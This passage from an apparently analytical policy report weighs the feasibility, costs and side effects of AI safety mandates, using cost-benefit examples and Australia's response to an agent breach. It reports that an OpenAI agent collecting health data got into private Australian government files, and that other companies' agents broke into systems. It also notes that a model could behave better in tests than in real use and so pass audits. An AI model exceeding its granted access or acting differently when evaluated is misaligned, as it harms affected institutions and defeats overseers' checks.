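Compliance with some rules is easy for anyone to check. If a developer must publish a safety framework, an official can look for it on its website. An official with an ordinary account can also test whether a chatbot's filters block certain requests. But outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses an unreleased model internally, so the company could break a rule about that use for months before anyone noticed.

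Incident reporting, which drew the widest agreement in 2024, is hard to verify. A regulator can check the reports it receives, but it will struggle to tell whether any are missing. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect public health data got into private files on Australian government websites. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI did not detect this until August. Until then, the company could have declared in good faith that it had no incident to report. A regulator would therefore want other sources of information as well, such as system logs that inspectors can sample, complaints from victims, or employees who can speak up safely.

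Labels on AI-generated content have a similar weakness. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer inserts into a model's output. Guha and colleagues note that specialists dispute how reliable watermarks are, particularly in text. If the law required watermarks and an official found an unmarked paragraph, the official would have no obvious way to tell whether the developer had failed to mark it, a user had rewritten it until the signal disappeared, or a person had written it unaided.

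When a duty is hard to verify, legislators can sometimes rewrite it as one that an inspector can check. An inspector cannot check whether a company "took safety seriously" before a release, but she can ask for a dated risk assessment with the name of the executive who approved it. However, she may learn little from that document about how carefully anyone thought about the risks.

### Staff, expertise and secure access

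Guha and colleagues assessed proposals for AI audits in the United States and found that no agency had the position or resources to conduct them. Hiring is a large part of the difficulty. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector for pay that universities cannot match, and governments rarely pay better than universities. A government that hires outside auditors instead still needs people who can judge whether the auditors are independent and whether their findings are accurate, and Guha and colleagues call both judgments notoriously difficult.

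Audits require money for equipment as well as salaries. An auditor who examines an unreleased model needs secure computers, secure rooms and vetted colleagues, or the audit could become the easiest way to steal the model. The Progressive describes proposals to cut the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US federal centre for testing AI models, by more than 40%. It would make little sense to give that agency responsibility for audits in the same year.

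The European experts were clearer about the need for well-resourced enforcement than about almost anything else. Ojanen and colleagues asked them what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changed. Sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities came first, with 84% calling this important and 67% very important. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before they have to comply fully, although the EU increasingly relies on them. Several respondents cited the EU's data protection law, which they thought the authorities had enforced weakly, including against ChatGPT. Ojanen and colleagues argue that the shortage of industry respondents matters less for this finding than for others, because companies also benefit from legal certainty.

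Even a simple duty to report works only if someone competent reads the reports. When OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach in September, it wrote to a low-level public email inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before, and the government still had no formal notice. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a software flaw after it was detected and now take about ten hours. A regulator that checks its reports once a day would be too slow for some of these incidents, even if the law were good.

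### Reaching those who cause the risk

A rule does limited good if it binds careful companies but misses the others. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. The developer of a closed model controls every point of access and can combine safety training, filters and user monitoring. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can run it on their own machines and alter it. A rule requiring companies to check their customers' identities can therefore miss people who download a free model and run it at home.

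Mandates are harder to enforce across national borders. A government can usually impose duties on a foreign company that sells to its citizens or keeps staff and computers in the country. It has much less power over a laboratory abroad that posts a model online for free.

RAND's experts seem to have had this in mind. In ThinkTankWeekly's summary, the average effectiveness of the measures was 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without malicious intent and 2.3 for malicious users. These averages cover many different measures, so they don't show how effective any single one is, but the order is what one would expect, because developers, unlike most terrorists, have offices, assets and reputations to protect.

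Large developers can also cause harm without any malicious user. Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents belonging to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of company and government computer systems in Australia and the United States in 2026. A rule that binds a handful of frontier developers would cover the source of such accidents well, though it might do much less about a terrorist with an open-weight model. Coverage therefore has to be judged risk by risk. Curl and Rozenshtein's framework helps because it separates the harm a law addresses from the actor it targets.

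Sometimes governments have better targets for regulation than AI developers. Guha and colleagues point out that a drug-discovery model much smaller than a large language model generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, and a rule about large language models would not have covered it. Anyone who wants to make a pathogen also needs a laboratory and raw materials. A government worried about bioweapons may achieve more by regulating laboratories and suppliers, if these are fewer than models and easier to find.

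A measure can also affect parties that its text never mentions. *GPS-Bench* uses as its main example the US export controls of October 2022, which barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, manufacturers and allied countries rearranged their supply chains, and China introduced controls of its own. An assessment of only the companies mentioned in the rule would have missed many of these responses.

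### What the duty would add

Additionality is easiest to judge from a single case. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian files in June, OpenAI noticed in August, and it told the government in September. If the law had required a report within two weeks of discovery, the government would have heard somewhat earlier and through a proper channel, but OpenAI would still have taken from June to August to notice. To shorten that delay, the law would have to make developers monitor their agents more closely, which is a different and more expensive measure.

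OpenAI eventually reported the breach without a legal duty to do so. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If they mean it, the law would change their behaviour only modestly, but it would matter far more for a company that would otherwise keep quiet. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have never disclosed, so the most important part of any estimate of the law's effect has to be guessed.

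New duties may also overlap with existing law. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that AI companies are already subject to legal rules.

She writes that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to them, and that several judges have let such lawsuits proceed past the initial stage. If she is right, a new general duty to take reasonable care would add less than its supporters expect. A duty to file reports or admit auditors would add more, because a lawsuit usually starts only after someone has been hurt.

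### Support that lasts

Companies will not spend much on complying with a rule that they expect to disappear, and good inspectors will not build a career enforcing it. The US administration that took office in January 2025 rescinded its predecessor's AI governance framework in its early days. In Europe, the same problem has developed more slowly. Ojanen and colleagues cite research finding that EU telecommunications law adapted well to new technology for years while the legislature's commitment to applying it flexibly declined. They worry that the Digital Omnibus, a package of 2025 proposals to simplify EU digital law, could remove some of the tools authorities need to enforce the AI Act.

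Expert approval alone does not provide this support. *GPS-Bench* treats a measure's adoption and whom it helps or harms as separate questions, and the handful of expert-backed but costly measures mentioned earlier suggests why. Companies that face large costs have a strong reason to lobby against a measure, while voters seldom notice a slightly lower risk of disaster.

Political attention does not follow the experts' list of risks. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, the Trump administration ordered a scheme for early government access to advanced models in response to reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at great speed. Fairness, labour and the concentration of power have received much less urgent attention. A sponsor may therefore have to work longer to get a measure against discrimination adopted than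 one against hacking.

### Australia changes course

Australia shows how quickly a judgement about feasibility can become outdated. Its government had proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and experts judged its existing measures inadequate. But the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its national AI plan of December 2025, even though nothing in the science had made them less workable. An observer that month could reasonably have concluded that Australia would not soon impose binding duties on frontier developers.

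Then OpenAI disclosed the breach. By 25 September 2026 ministers were discussing new laws from 2027 that might include mandatory reporting and stricter oversight of data centres (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It now plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). According to HeadTopics, the regulator would also evaluate models independently, and companies that reported on time could get some protection from penalties.

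OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not accessed patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach as minor. But the breach showed a gap in legal authority. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Burke wants criminal law to account for the actions of AI systems, so that nobody can escape liability by claiming not to have known "the computer was loaded".

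Australia has not yet passed the tests, however. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty. The criminal offence of failing to prevent harm is also still under study. The government has not released the review's findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations fit what went wrong. It plans to introduce the legislation next year, and the new regulator will have to compete with other employers for specialists. The plans do address coverage by including mandatory evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends, but it is unclear how Australia would enforce this against a developer with no business in the country.

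### Feasibility can change

Supporters of strict rules can fairly object that these tests favour the status quo. Khan rejects the view that government is incapable of managing AI, arguing that the United States built and regulated railways and nuclear energy and supervises banks and dangerous medicines. Legislators had to create the agencies that do this work, and a similar survey beforehand might have found aviation inspectors or drug reviewers infeasible too.

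The RAND result is particularly open to this objection. Suppose officials read that mandatory audits are unpromising and put all their effort into voluntary standards, so they hire no audit supervisors, fund no secure facilities and draft no legislation. Ten years later, another panel sees that none of this preparation has been done and again finds mandatory audits infeasible. The forecast would have been accurate partly because people acted on it. Romanosky and colleagues' advice is still sensible for a company or a charity, which has little influence over Congress. It is less suitable for members of Congress, because their own votes help determine whether a law is feasible.

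But incidents do not reliably make hard measures possible. Guha and colleagues describe how a breakthrough in synthetic biology in 2010 led to a congressional hearing, fears of home-made bioweapons and calls for urgent regulation. The predicted disasters did not follow. A government that had passed whatever was politically possible then might have burdened much harmless research. Alarm can also produce less than supporters of regulation hope for. The US scheme for early access to models, for example, was voluntary.

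Preparing for a measure is better than waiting for a disaster or ruling the measure out. Casper and his co-authors wrote their study of a hypothetical AI-enabled attack partly so that discussion after a real one would be better informed. Governments can prepare legislation in the same way, by settling the definitions, powers and appeals procedure while there is time to debate them. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with rules that would give the government better information, for example through reports of adverse events, and ways of overseeing third-party audits. They warn against creating a new super-agency. These modest steps would leave a government better able to judge and run a stricter regime if it later wanted one.

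Money and new powers will not remove every obstacle. A law cannot make watermarks reliable, and no single country can control every open-weight model. A government that turns down a well-rated measure should therefore record which obstacle was decisive. A lack of staff to run the measure is a reason to start hiring, while the lack of any way to check it is a reason to fund research and look for another measure in the meantime.

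### When someone else should carry out the measure

A government can require others to carry out a measure, and sometimes no requirement is needed. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, existing literature and five tabletop exercises to examine what businesses and civil society could do about risks from advanced AI. They suggest that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes keep a separate risk function and document safety cases. Smaller users could start with less, such as naming an executive in charge and listing where they use AI. Large purchasers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with them.

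An actor outside government is most useful where it already has the information and the leverage. A hospital group buying an AI system can refuse to sign without an independent audit, and it doesn't need a new statute or risk compelling speech. An insurer can charge a developer with weak security more, and it stands to lose its own money if it misjudges the risk. Both can change their terms within months, which is easier than replacing a poor law, so contracts seem a good way to handle a measure whose details are still unsettled.

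Pressure from buyers and insurers works less well when the people at risk are not the customers. A buyer will pay to avoid a system that fails in its own hospital, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or an attack on someone else's power grid. Insurers may exclude such losses, and a developer that gives its model away may have neither a large buyer nor an insurer to satisfy. Private actors also cannot force a company to open its records if it would rather lose their business. For severe risks to third parties, the government usually has to require the measure, even when independent auditors, cloud providers or developers carry out most of it.

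## How should side effects be weighed against risk reduction?

A government that requires a safety measure is also responsible for its side effects. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen may also stop it from telling a nurse how the pathogen spreads. Ratings of risk reduction cover only the first effect, so anyone choosing between measures needs some way to compare the two.

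### How safety measures cause harm

Uuk and colleagues defined filtering as monitoring for dangerous outputs, such as code that looks like malware or the genome sequence of a virus, and for inputs that break a company's usage rules. Filtering's most direct harm is the loss of useful services. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model receives ten million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 90 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if one dangerous answer might help to start an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome were mildly offensive text.

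A filter can therefore be worth using against one risk but not another. The surveyed experts had far more confidence in filters against CBRN risks than against harm to democratic processes, perhaps because a viral genome is easier to recognise than a misleading claim about an election. Mistakes also do more harm in the second case, because wrongly blocking political argument damages the debate the filter is meant to protect.

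Identity checks mainly threaten privacy and access. A company that asks for passports has to store them, or at least a record of them, and can then connect a name to everything that person has asked. A data breach would expose both. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents or employees preparing to report their employers, have good reasons to stay anonymous. The harm depends largely on how many people the rule covers. Uuk and colleagues asked only about checks for models with very high potential for misuse and for users who produce large amounts of output. A law that required checks on every user of every chatbot would do much more harm, probably for little extra safety.

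Fixed costs hurt small firms most. If an identity system costs $2 million to build, a company with billions in revenue will barely notice, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank may close. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that poorly designed rules can suppress innovation and entrench dominant companies. They also cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the regulated firms, because those firms have much more at stake in each rule than any individual voter. A large developer's support for a costly mandate is therefore weak evidence that the mandate is harmless.

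Rules can also push activity towards people who ignore them. A user whom one company turns away may find another that accepts them without checks, or download an open-weight model. Carvão and colleagues note that firms may move to less regulated jurisdictions, or design around a rule in ways that preserve the risk and make it harder to see. The second outcome is worse than a measure that has no effect, because a careful company could at least notice and report suspicious requests before the rule, and afterwards there may be nobody monitoring them.

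Measures that produce information can leak it to people who would misuse it. A detailed report of how an AI agent broke into a server is as useful to attackers as to other developers until someone fixes the flaw. This is presumably one reason *AI Security Priorities* recommends dedicated, trusted systems for sharing incidents. Finally, a measure can create false assurance. If a hospital stops testing an AI system because the developer has passed an audit that never covered hospital use, patients may be less safe than before.

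Some side effects are good. Mandatory incident reports would produce the data on incident rates that researchers now lack, even if no single report prevented an accident. A new method of attack can show up in filter logs before it spreads. Governments can also reduce a bad side effect by combining measures. For example, Uuk and colleagues' list includes access for vetted researchers, with technical and legal protection, which would let safety researchers do work that an identity check or a filter had blocked.

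### What happened to apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an idea of how large such effects might be and how hard they are to measure. Since May 2018, it has required organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. It imposes a broad duty on technology companies in order to protect people from harms that are hard to value in money, though it is not an AI safety measure.

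*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. Over the surrounding months, about a third of all available apps left the store. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

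The departing apps accounted for only about 3% of use, so few people can have missed them. The apps that developers never launched may have mattered more, because developers struggle to predict which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how people choose between apps to estimate that the fall in new apps would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run.

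Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of unaffected apps to help them separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in 2018, partly because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that handle EU residents' data. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, while the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They took the similar rates as a sign of how far the law reached, but the rates could equally mean that something else was removing apps everywhere.

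Two researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that a Google policy change might explain the app exits. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and it then began its first big clear-out of outdated apps in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. The number of apps on Apple's App Store did not drop in the same way, although Apple's developers faced the same law. Janßen and colleagues had concluded that the relevant changes to Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the Oxford researchers argue that they overlooked this one.

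The critique seriously weakens the claim about apps leaving. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues also found that new apps fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot be the cause. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably deterred some useful apps. The 32% loss is much less certain, because it comes from a model that attributes the whole fall in new apps to the law.

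The study also measured some of the privacy protection that the GDPR was meant to provide. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about half to about 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. But the estimate of consumer surplus leaves out any privacy benefit that users did not notice. Even a perfect version of the study would have shown the GDPR's side effects but not whether its benefits justified them.

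Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the wider evidence in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026). They had expected modest effects at most. They concluded that the GDPR was, on balance, significantly harming innovation in Europe, although several widely discussed papers had serious flaws. Some of the evidence is less dramatic than the app study. One set of German studies found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but a small shift in the type of innovation: sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms accounted for much of this shift.

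The GDPR also had good side effects. It created an industry that sells compliance software, and large American financial companies that reorganised their data to comply then found it easier to adopt AI. But much of the new industry developed in the United States. A government that counts on a safety mandate to stimulate its own auditing or security firms may find that foreign firms get the business.

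### Putting gains and losses into one sum

A government can combine these considerations in a simple formula:

net benefit = L × e × a × c − (K + S)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The expected loss from the risk over a set period if nobody carried out the measure: the probability of each possible harm times its size, added together |
| e | The proportion of that loss that the measure would prevent if everyone did it well |
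| a | Additionality, the share of this reduction that would not happen without the government's action |
| c | The chance that developers and regulators carry out the measure faithfully |
| K | The cost of compliance and enforcement |
| S | The net cost of side effects, including any new risks; it is negative if the good side effects outweigh the bad |

The costs should cover the same period as the loss and include only what the government's action adds. If a developer already pays for audits, a mandate does not add that expense, though it may add the expense of documenting the audits for an inspector. The formula treats faithful execution as all or nothing. Where imperfect execution would still do some good, c can stand for the average share of the full effect that the measure achieves.

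The formula does not multiply S by c because poor execution reduces the benefits but not necessarily the side effects. For example, a careless identity check may let criminals through and still turn away people without passports.

Expert ratings of measures mostly concern e. They contain almost nothing about a or c, because Uuk and colleagues' respondents assumed ideal enforcement. The percentages measure agreement, so they can't be used directly as values of e.

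### Two invented measures

Suppose a risk has an expected loss of $10 billion over five years, and a government is considering two measures against it. Measure A is more effective than Measure B, but most large developers already use A, while hardly anyone uses B.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction if done well (e) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Additionality (a) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of faithful execution (c) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
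| Expected reduction from the mandate (e × a × c) | 3.2% | 5.04% |
| Benefit | $320 million | $504 million |
| Costs (K + S) | $400 million | $150 million |
| Net benefit | −$80 million | +$354 million |

In a survey on which measure reduces risk more, A would correctly rank first. Of the two, though, only B would be worth mandating, because a mandate for A would lose money.

The calculation also shows which disagreements are worth settling. Measure A would break even if its additionality were 0.25 instead of 0.2, and it would match B at about 0.47. A government considering A would therefore learn more from finding out how many developers already do it, and how likely they are to stop, than from another survey of its effectiveness. For B, the side effects are more worth studying. B stays worthwhile unless they cost $354 million more than expected.

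The expected loss, L, is usually the least certain number. Instead of estimating it precisely, a government can calculate how large it would have to be for each measure to pay for itself. Dividing A's cost of $400 million by 0.032 gives a break-even loss of $12.5 billion. Dividing B's $150 million by 0.0504 gives about $3 billion. Officials who disagree about whether the expected loss is $5 billion or $9 billion don't need to settle the question, because only B pays for itself at either figure.

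Rough expert estimates can be good enough for this purpose. The Delphi panel described earlier gave each of five AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations. If a catastrophe costs at least $100 billion, one of the panel's thresholds, each of those risks has an expected loss of at least $10 billion. If the panel is right and B works against the whole of one such risk, B passes comfortably. A needs an expected loss of $12.5 billion, so the $10 billion minimum doesn't show whether it passes.

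### Why effects do not add up

Two measures that each prevent 30% of failures together prevent 51%, not 60%, if they work independently. Of 100 failures, the first measure stops 30 and leaves 70. The second stops 30% of those 70, which is 21, for a total of 51.

Two measures together stop fewer failures if they tend to catch the same ones. If each catches 30 failures and 20 of those are the same, together they stop 40 rather than 60. If all 30 are the same, the second measure adds only a backup in case the first breaks down.

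Whether a measure is worth adopting can depend on which measures are already in place. With an expected loss of $10 billion, and setting aside additionality and execution, each of the two measures would prevent $3 billion of losses alone. Once the first is in place, the second prevents only $2.1 billion. If the second costs $2.5 billion, it is worth adopting by itself but not in addition to the first. A government that assesses every proposal separately and adopts all that pass may therefore pay for much more protection than it gets.

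Several of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend seem likely to overlap. Third-party audits, pre-release risk assessments and external assessments of a company's tests all examine a model before release. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use might get past all three. Filters and incident reports work after release, so they have a better chance of catching what the earlier checks missed. A government that already requires audits might gain more from a lower-rated measure that catches different failures than from the next highest-rated measure.

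### What the formula strains to include

L is hardest to estimate for catastrophes. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening over five years, the expected loss is $10 billion, as in the example. At one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion, and both A and B are well worth their cost. At one in 10,000, it is $1 billion, and neither is worth its cost. Well-informed people could believe any of these probabilities, and there may never be enough data to show who is right. Break-even analysis helps a little by showing that A is worth its cost if the probability is above one in 800, and B if it is above about one in 3,400, but few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

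Averaging also makes a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion look no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. A large country could pay $10 billion out of its budget, but it might never recover from losing $10 trillion. A government may reasonably pay more than $10 billion to eliminate the risk of the larger loss, much as a family pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim.

Some losses are also irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, while one that delays publication by six months can still publish later. This is a reason to favour caution when waiting does little harm. But safety measures can do permanent damage too. Nobody can retrieve leaked passport scans, and a start-up that closed because of a rule will not reopen when the legislature repeals it.

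Carvão and colleagues describe a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Acting early on poor information is more defensible if the rule is easy to undo, for instance because it expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

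The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Filters against bioweapons would protect nearly everyone slightly, but their mistakes would heavily burden a few thousand biologists. An analyst can give more weight to losses for people who are poor or already disadvantaged, but the choice of weight is a moral judgement on which reasonable people will differ. At the least, a government should publish a breakdown of who gains and who loses alongside the total.

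Side effects on rights are harder to weigh. A state that recorded every question its citizens asked a chatbot could probably prevent some crimes. Most people in a democracy would still object, because they think no benefit, however large, justifies violating the right to private thought and inquiry. On this view, a right is a constraint that rules out an option before anyone adds up its benefits. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took this approach when they marked legal action against news organisations that spread fake news as non-viable because it would threaten free speech and a free press. But it is hard to decide which interests to treat this way. Almost every safety measure affects someone's privacy or freedom to do business, and if every such interest were absolute, governments could require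 almost nothing.

The formula also ignores what a government might learn. Suppose officials think measure A's additionality is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A mandate would lose $240 million at 0.1 and gain $80 million at 0.3, which averages to the $80 million loss in the table. If a $10 million trial would show which figure is correct, the government could adopt A only at 0.3. It would then have an even chance of gaining $80 million or nothing, an average gain of $40 million, or $30 million after paying for the trial. A measure that fails as an immediate mandate can therefore still deserve a pilot, provided the result could change the decision.

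### Precaution and scoring as alternatives

The formula is a simple form of cost-benefit analysis, which forces people to state their assumptions and makes unlike measures comparable. Critics object that it favours whatever already has a price. The GDPR study illustrates this objection well, since it estimated the value of lost apps but not of privacy. The study never compared the law's costs with its benefits, but a reader who remembers only the 32% will think the law failed.

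Precautionary methods start from possible harm rather than expected harm. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions place the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. That requirement is appealing where nobody can estimate L and a mistake would be permanent.

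The usual objection to precaution is that it applies to safety measures as well as to the risks they address. A strict filter might block work on a vaccine, and a pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. A rule against taking any serious, uncertain risk would then forbid both adopting the measure and doing without it, so it would not help regulators decide which danger to prioritize. Carvão and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that regulators, like everyone else, overreact to vivid dangers and neglect others.

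The objection refutes the strongest version of the principle but not a limited one. A government can act without a reliable estimate of L when a measure is fairly cheap and its worst plausible result is much milder than that of the risk. Secure storage for dangerous model weights probably meets both conditions. A general licensing system would need a fuller argument, because it could keep smaller companies out of the market for years.

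In multi-criteria analysis, analysts score each option on several criteria, such as safety, cost, fairness and public support, and then weight the scores. Because not every effect has to be given a monetary value, the analysis can include values that cost-benefit studies tend to omit. The objection is that the weights can decide the result and nobody can prove a weight correct. A high score on one criterion can also compensate for a very low score on another, unless the method sets minimum standards.

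Carvão and colleagues accept that no method of policy analysis is free of value judgements, and argue that these judgements should be visible and open to challenge. Their tool scores AI proposals on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. It measures how much a proposal emphasises each goal, not whether the proposal would achieve it. A bill with long passages on safety could score highly on that goal without making anyone safer, so the tool is better suited to comparing the aims of bills than to ranking them.

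### Two rankings that count cost

*AI Security Priorities* used a formula that resembles the first half of a cost-benefit sum:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of projects at a workshop. Seven others estimated the effort each project would take, including money, coordination and organisational difficulty. Two researchers then counted existing projects using public sources. Adding one to that count includes the proposed project. Dividing by the total roughly allows for additionality, assuming that every project in an area contributes equally.

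The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness were very different. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first on importance, at 46.89, but scored only 0.18 on cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources ranked first on cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, but scored only 8.75 on importance. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems did well on both, scoring 36.83 on importance and 1.74 on cost-effectiveness. The latter was the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the paper leaves these protocols out of its headline list of the ten most cost-effective areas and notes this in an appendix.

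Effort and crowding affect the second ranking much more than importance does. Importance varies about fivefold among the 20 highest-placed projects. Effort multiplied by the number of efforts, inferred from the published scores, is about 4 for the resource hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which protects model weights and data while a computer is processing them. A small, easy project can therefore rank highly even if it would achieve little. This suits a foundation choosing its next grant, but a government that has to prevent a serious attack may also need high-effort projects such as a secure data centre, because even many resource hubs would not provide the same protection.

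The importance scores are also sensitive to a few experts' ratings. The researchers converted ratings from one to five into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert who moves from four to five raises the average of a full panel of 14 by more than six points. First and tenth place on importance are less than 12 points apart, which is about the effect of two experts making that change. The formula also has no separate term for side effects. Experts could penalize a harmful project by giving it the lowest rating, which has a negative score, but the results do not show whether any of them considered side effects.

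Irregular, a company that sells testing and auditing services, employs several of the paper's authors, and the paper discloses that recommendations on auditing could enlarge the company's market. Independent reviewers at RAND checked the methods with this in mind. The conflict of interest does not invalidate the high score for auditing protocols, but a government should look for support for it from people with no financial interest in auditing.

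Barnett and colleagues used a multi-criteria method and varied the weights to see what would happen. They studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed possible actions, 31 of them for political manipulation alone, which makes more than two billion possible combinations. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, to look for packages that scored well on this function:

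score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public preference

The Greek letters are the weights. For harm reduction, a language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a package of policies were in force. A model prompted to match ordinary people's ratings then scored how severe and widespread the harm remained. The four researchers rated costs themselves, from one (manageable within existing budgets) to three (substantial new funding or major changes), and gave a four to anything legally or technically unworkable. A single four excluded an action whenever cost counted. Public preference combined how strongly people agreed with an action and how high a priority they gave it.

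When the search counted only harm reduction, it chose 11 actions on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When it weighted all three criteria about equally, it usually chose just one action, yet severity still fell by 1.28 points, nearly three-quarters as much. This suggests that extra measures may add little. However, the figures describe how harmful a rewritten story seems, and nobody has checked them against real harm. Human readers also hardly agreed with one another about the stories. On the larger of the two sets of ratings, agreement measured 0.07, where 1 is perfect.

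The packages are also short partly because of how they were scored. Barnett and colleagues added up the costs of all the actions in a package but averaged their popularity. Each extra action therefore increased the cost, but raised the public score only if it was more popular than the package's average. Averaging both measures, or adding up both, could produce longer or shorter packages from the same data.

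When Barnett and colleagues removed cost from the score, two-thirds of the runs chose at least one action that the panel had called non-viable, such as labelling every AI-generated social media post, which the panel thought technically impossible. They recommend excluding such actions at the start instead of giving them a very high cost. They acknowledge that their cost scale is coarse and merges legal, political and technical obstacles into one number. Like *AI Security Priorities*, their method has no separate term for harm to third parties, so an identity check that was cheap for a company but shut out thousands of legitimate users could be scored as low-cost.

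In one proposed sequence for real use, experts first remove non-viable actions, the search then finds packages that reduce harm, a second panel estimates costs, and the public votes on what remains. But people who would lose access or privacy often notice a side effect before any expert does, and by the time they vote, they could only reject a measure that an earlier conversation might have fixed.

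## How well do voluntary safety commitments hold without a legal duty?

In the invented comparison of two measures, a mandate for Measure A lost money because most large developers already used it. That result depends on developers continuing to use A voluntarily. If many of them would drop it once it became expensive, a mandate would add more than the comparison assumed and might be worth its cost. A government therefore needs some idea of how firmly companies keep to practices that no law requires.

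### Why companies take on the cost

Some precautions are in a developer's own interest even without a legal duty. Guarding model weights against theft protects its most valuable asset, and some customers insist on outside tests. Frontier developers also compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety and can easily find work elsewhere. A company that tests carefully will have a better defence if someone sues it after an accident. It may also hope that legislators will copy its practice into law instead of writing harsher rules, or decide that no law is necessary.

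These reasons weaken in fairly predictable ways. A company's reputation depends only on what outsiders can see, so it has more reason to publish test results than to control internal use. Liability deters less when nobody can trace the harm to its source, or when the damage would exceed the company's assets. The hope of shaping regulation fades if the legislature loses interest. And while an inexpensive precaution, such as a filter, may be enough today, a company may later need a much more expensive one, such as delaying a model for a year while competitors release theirs.

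According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the underlying problem is that the company that slows down or restricts its product bears the burden, while the benefit spreads across the industry and the public. Adoption can then lag even when the science is ready. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery comparatively mature, and say the remaining constraints are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

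### Two companies and one precaution

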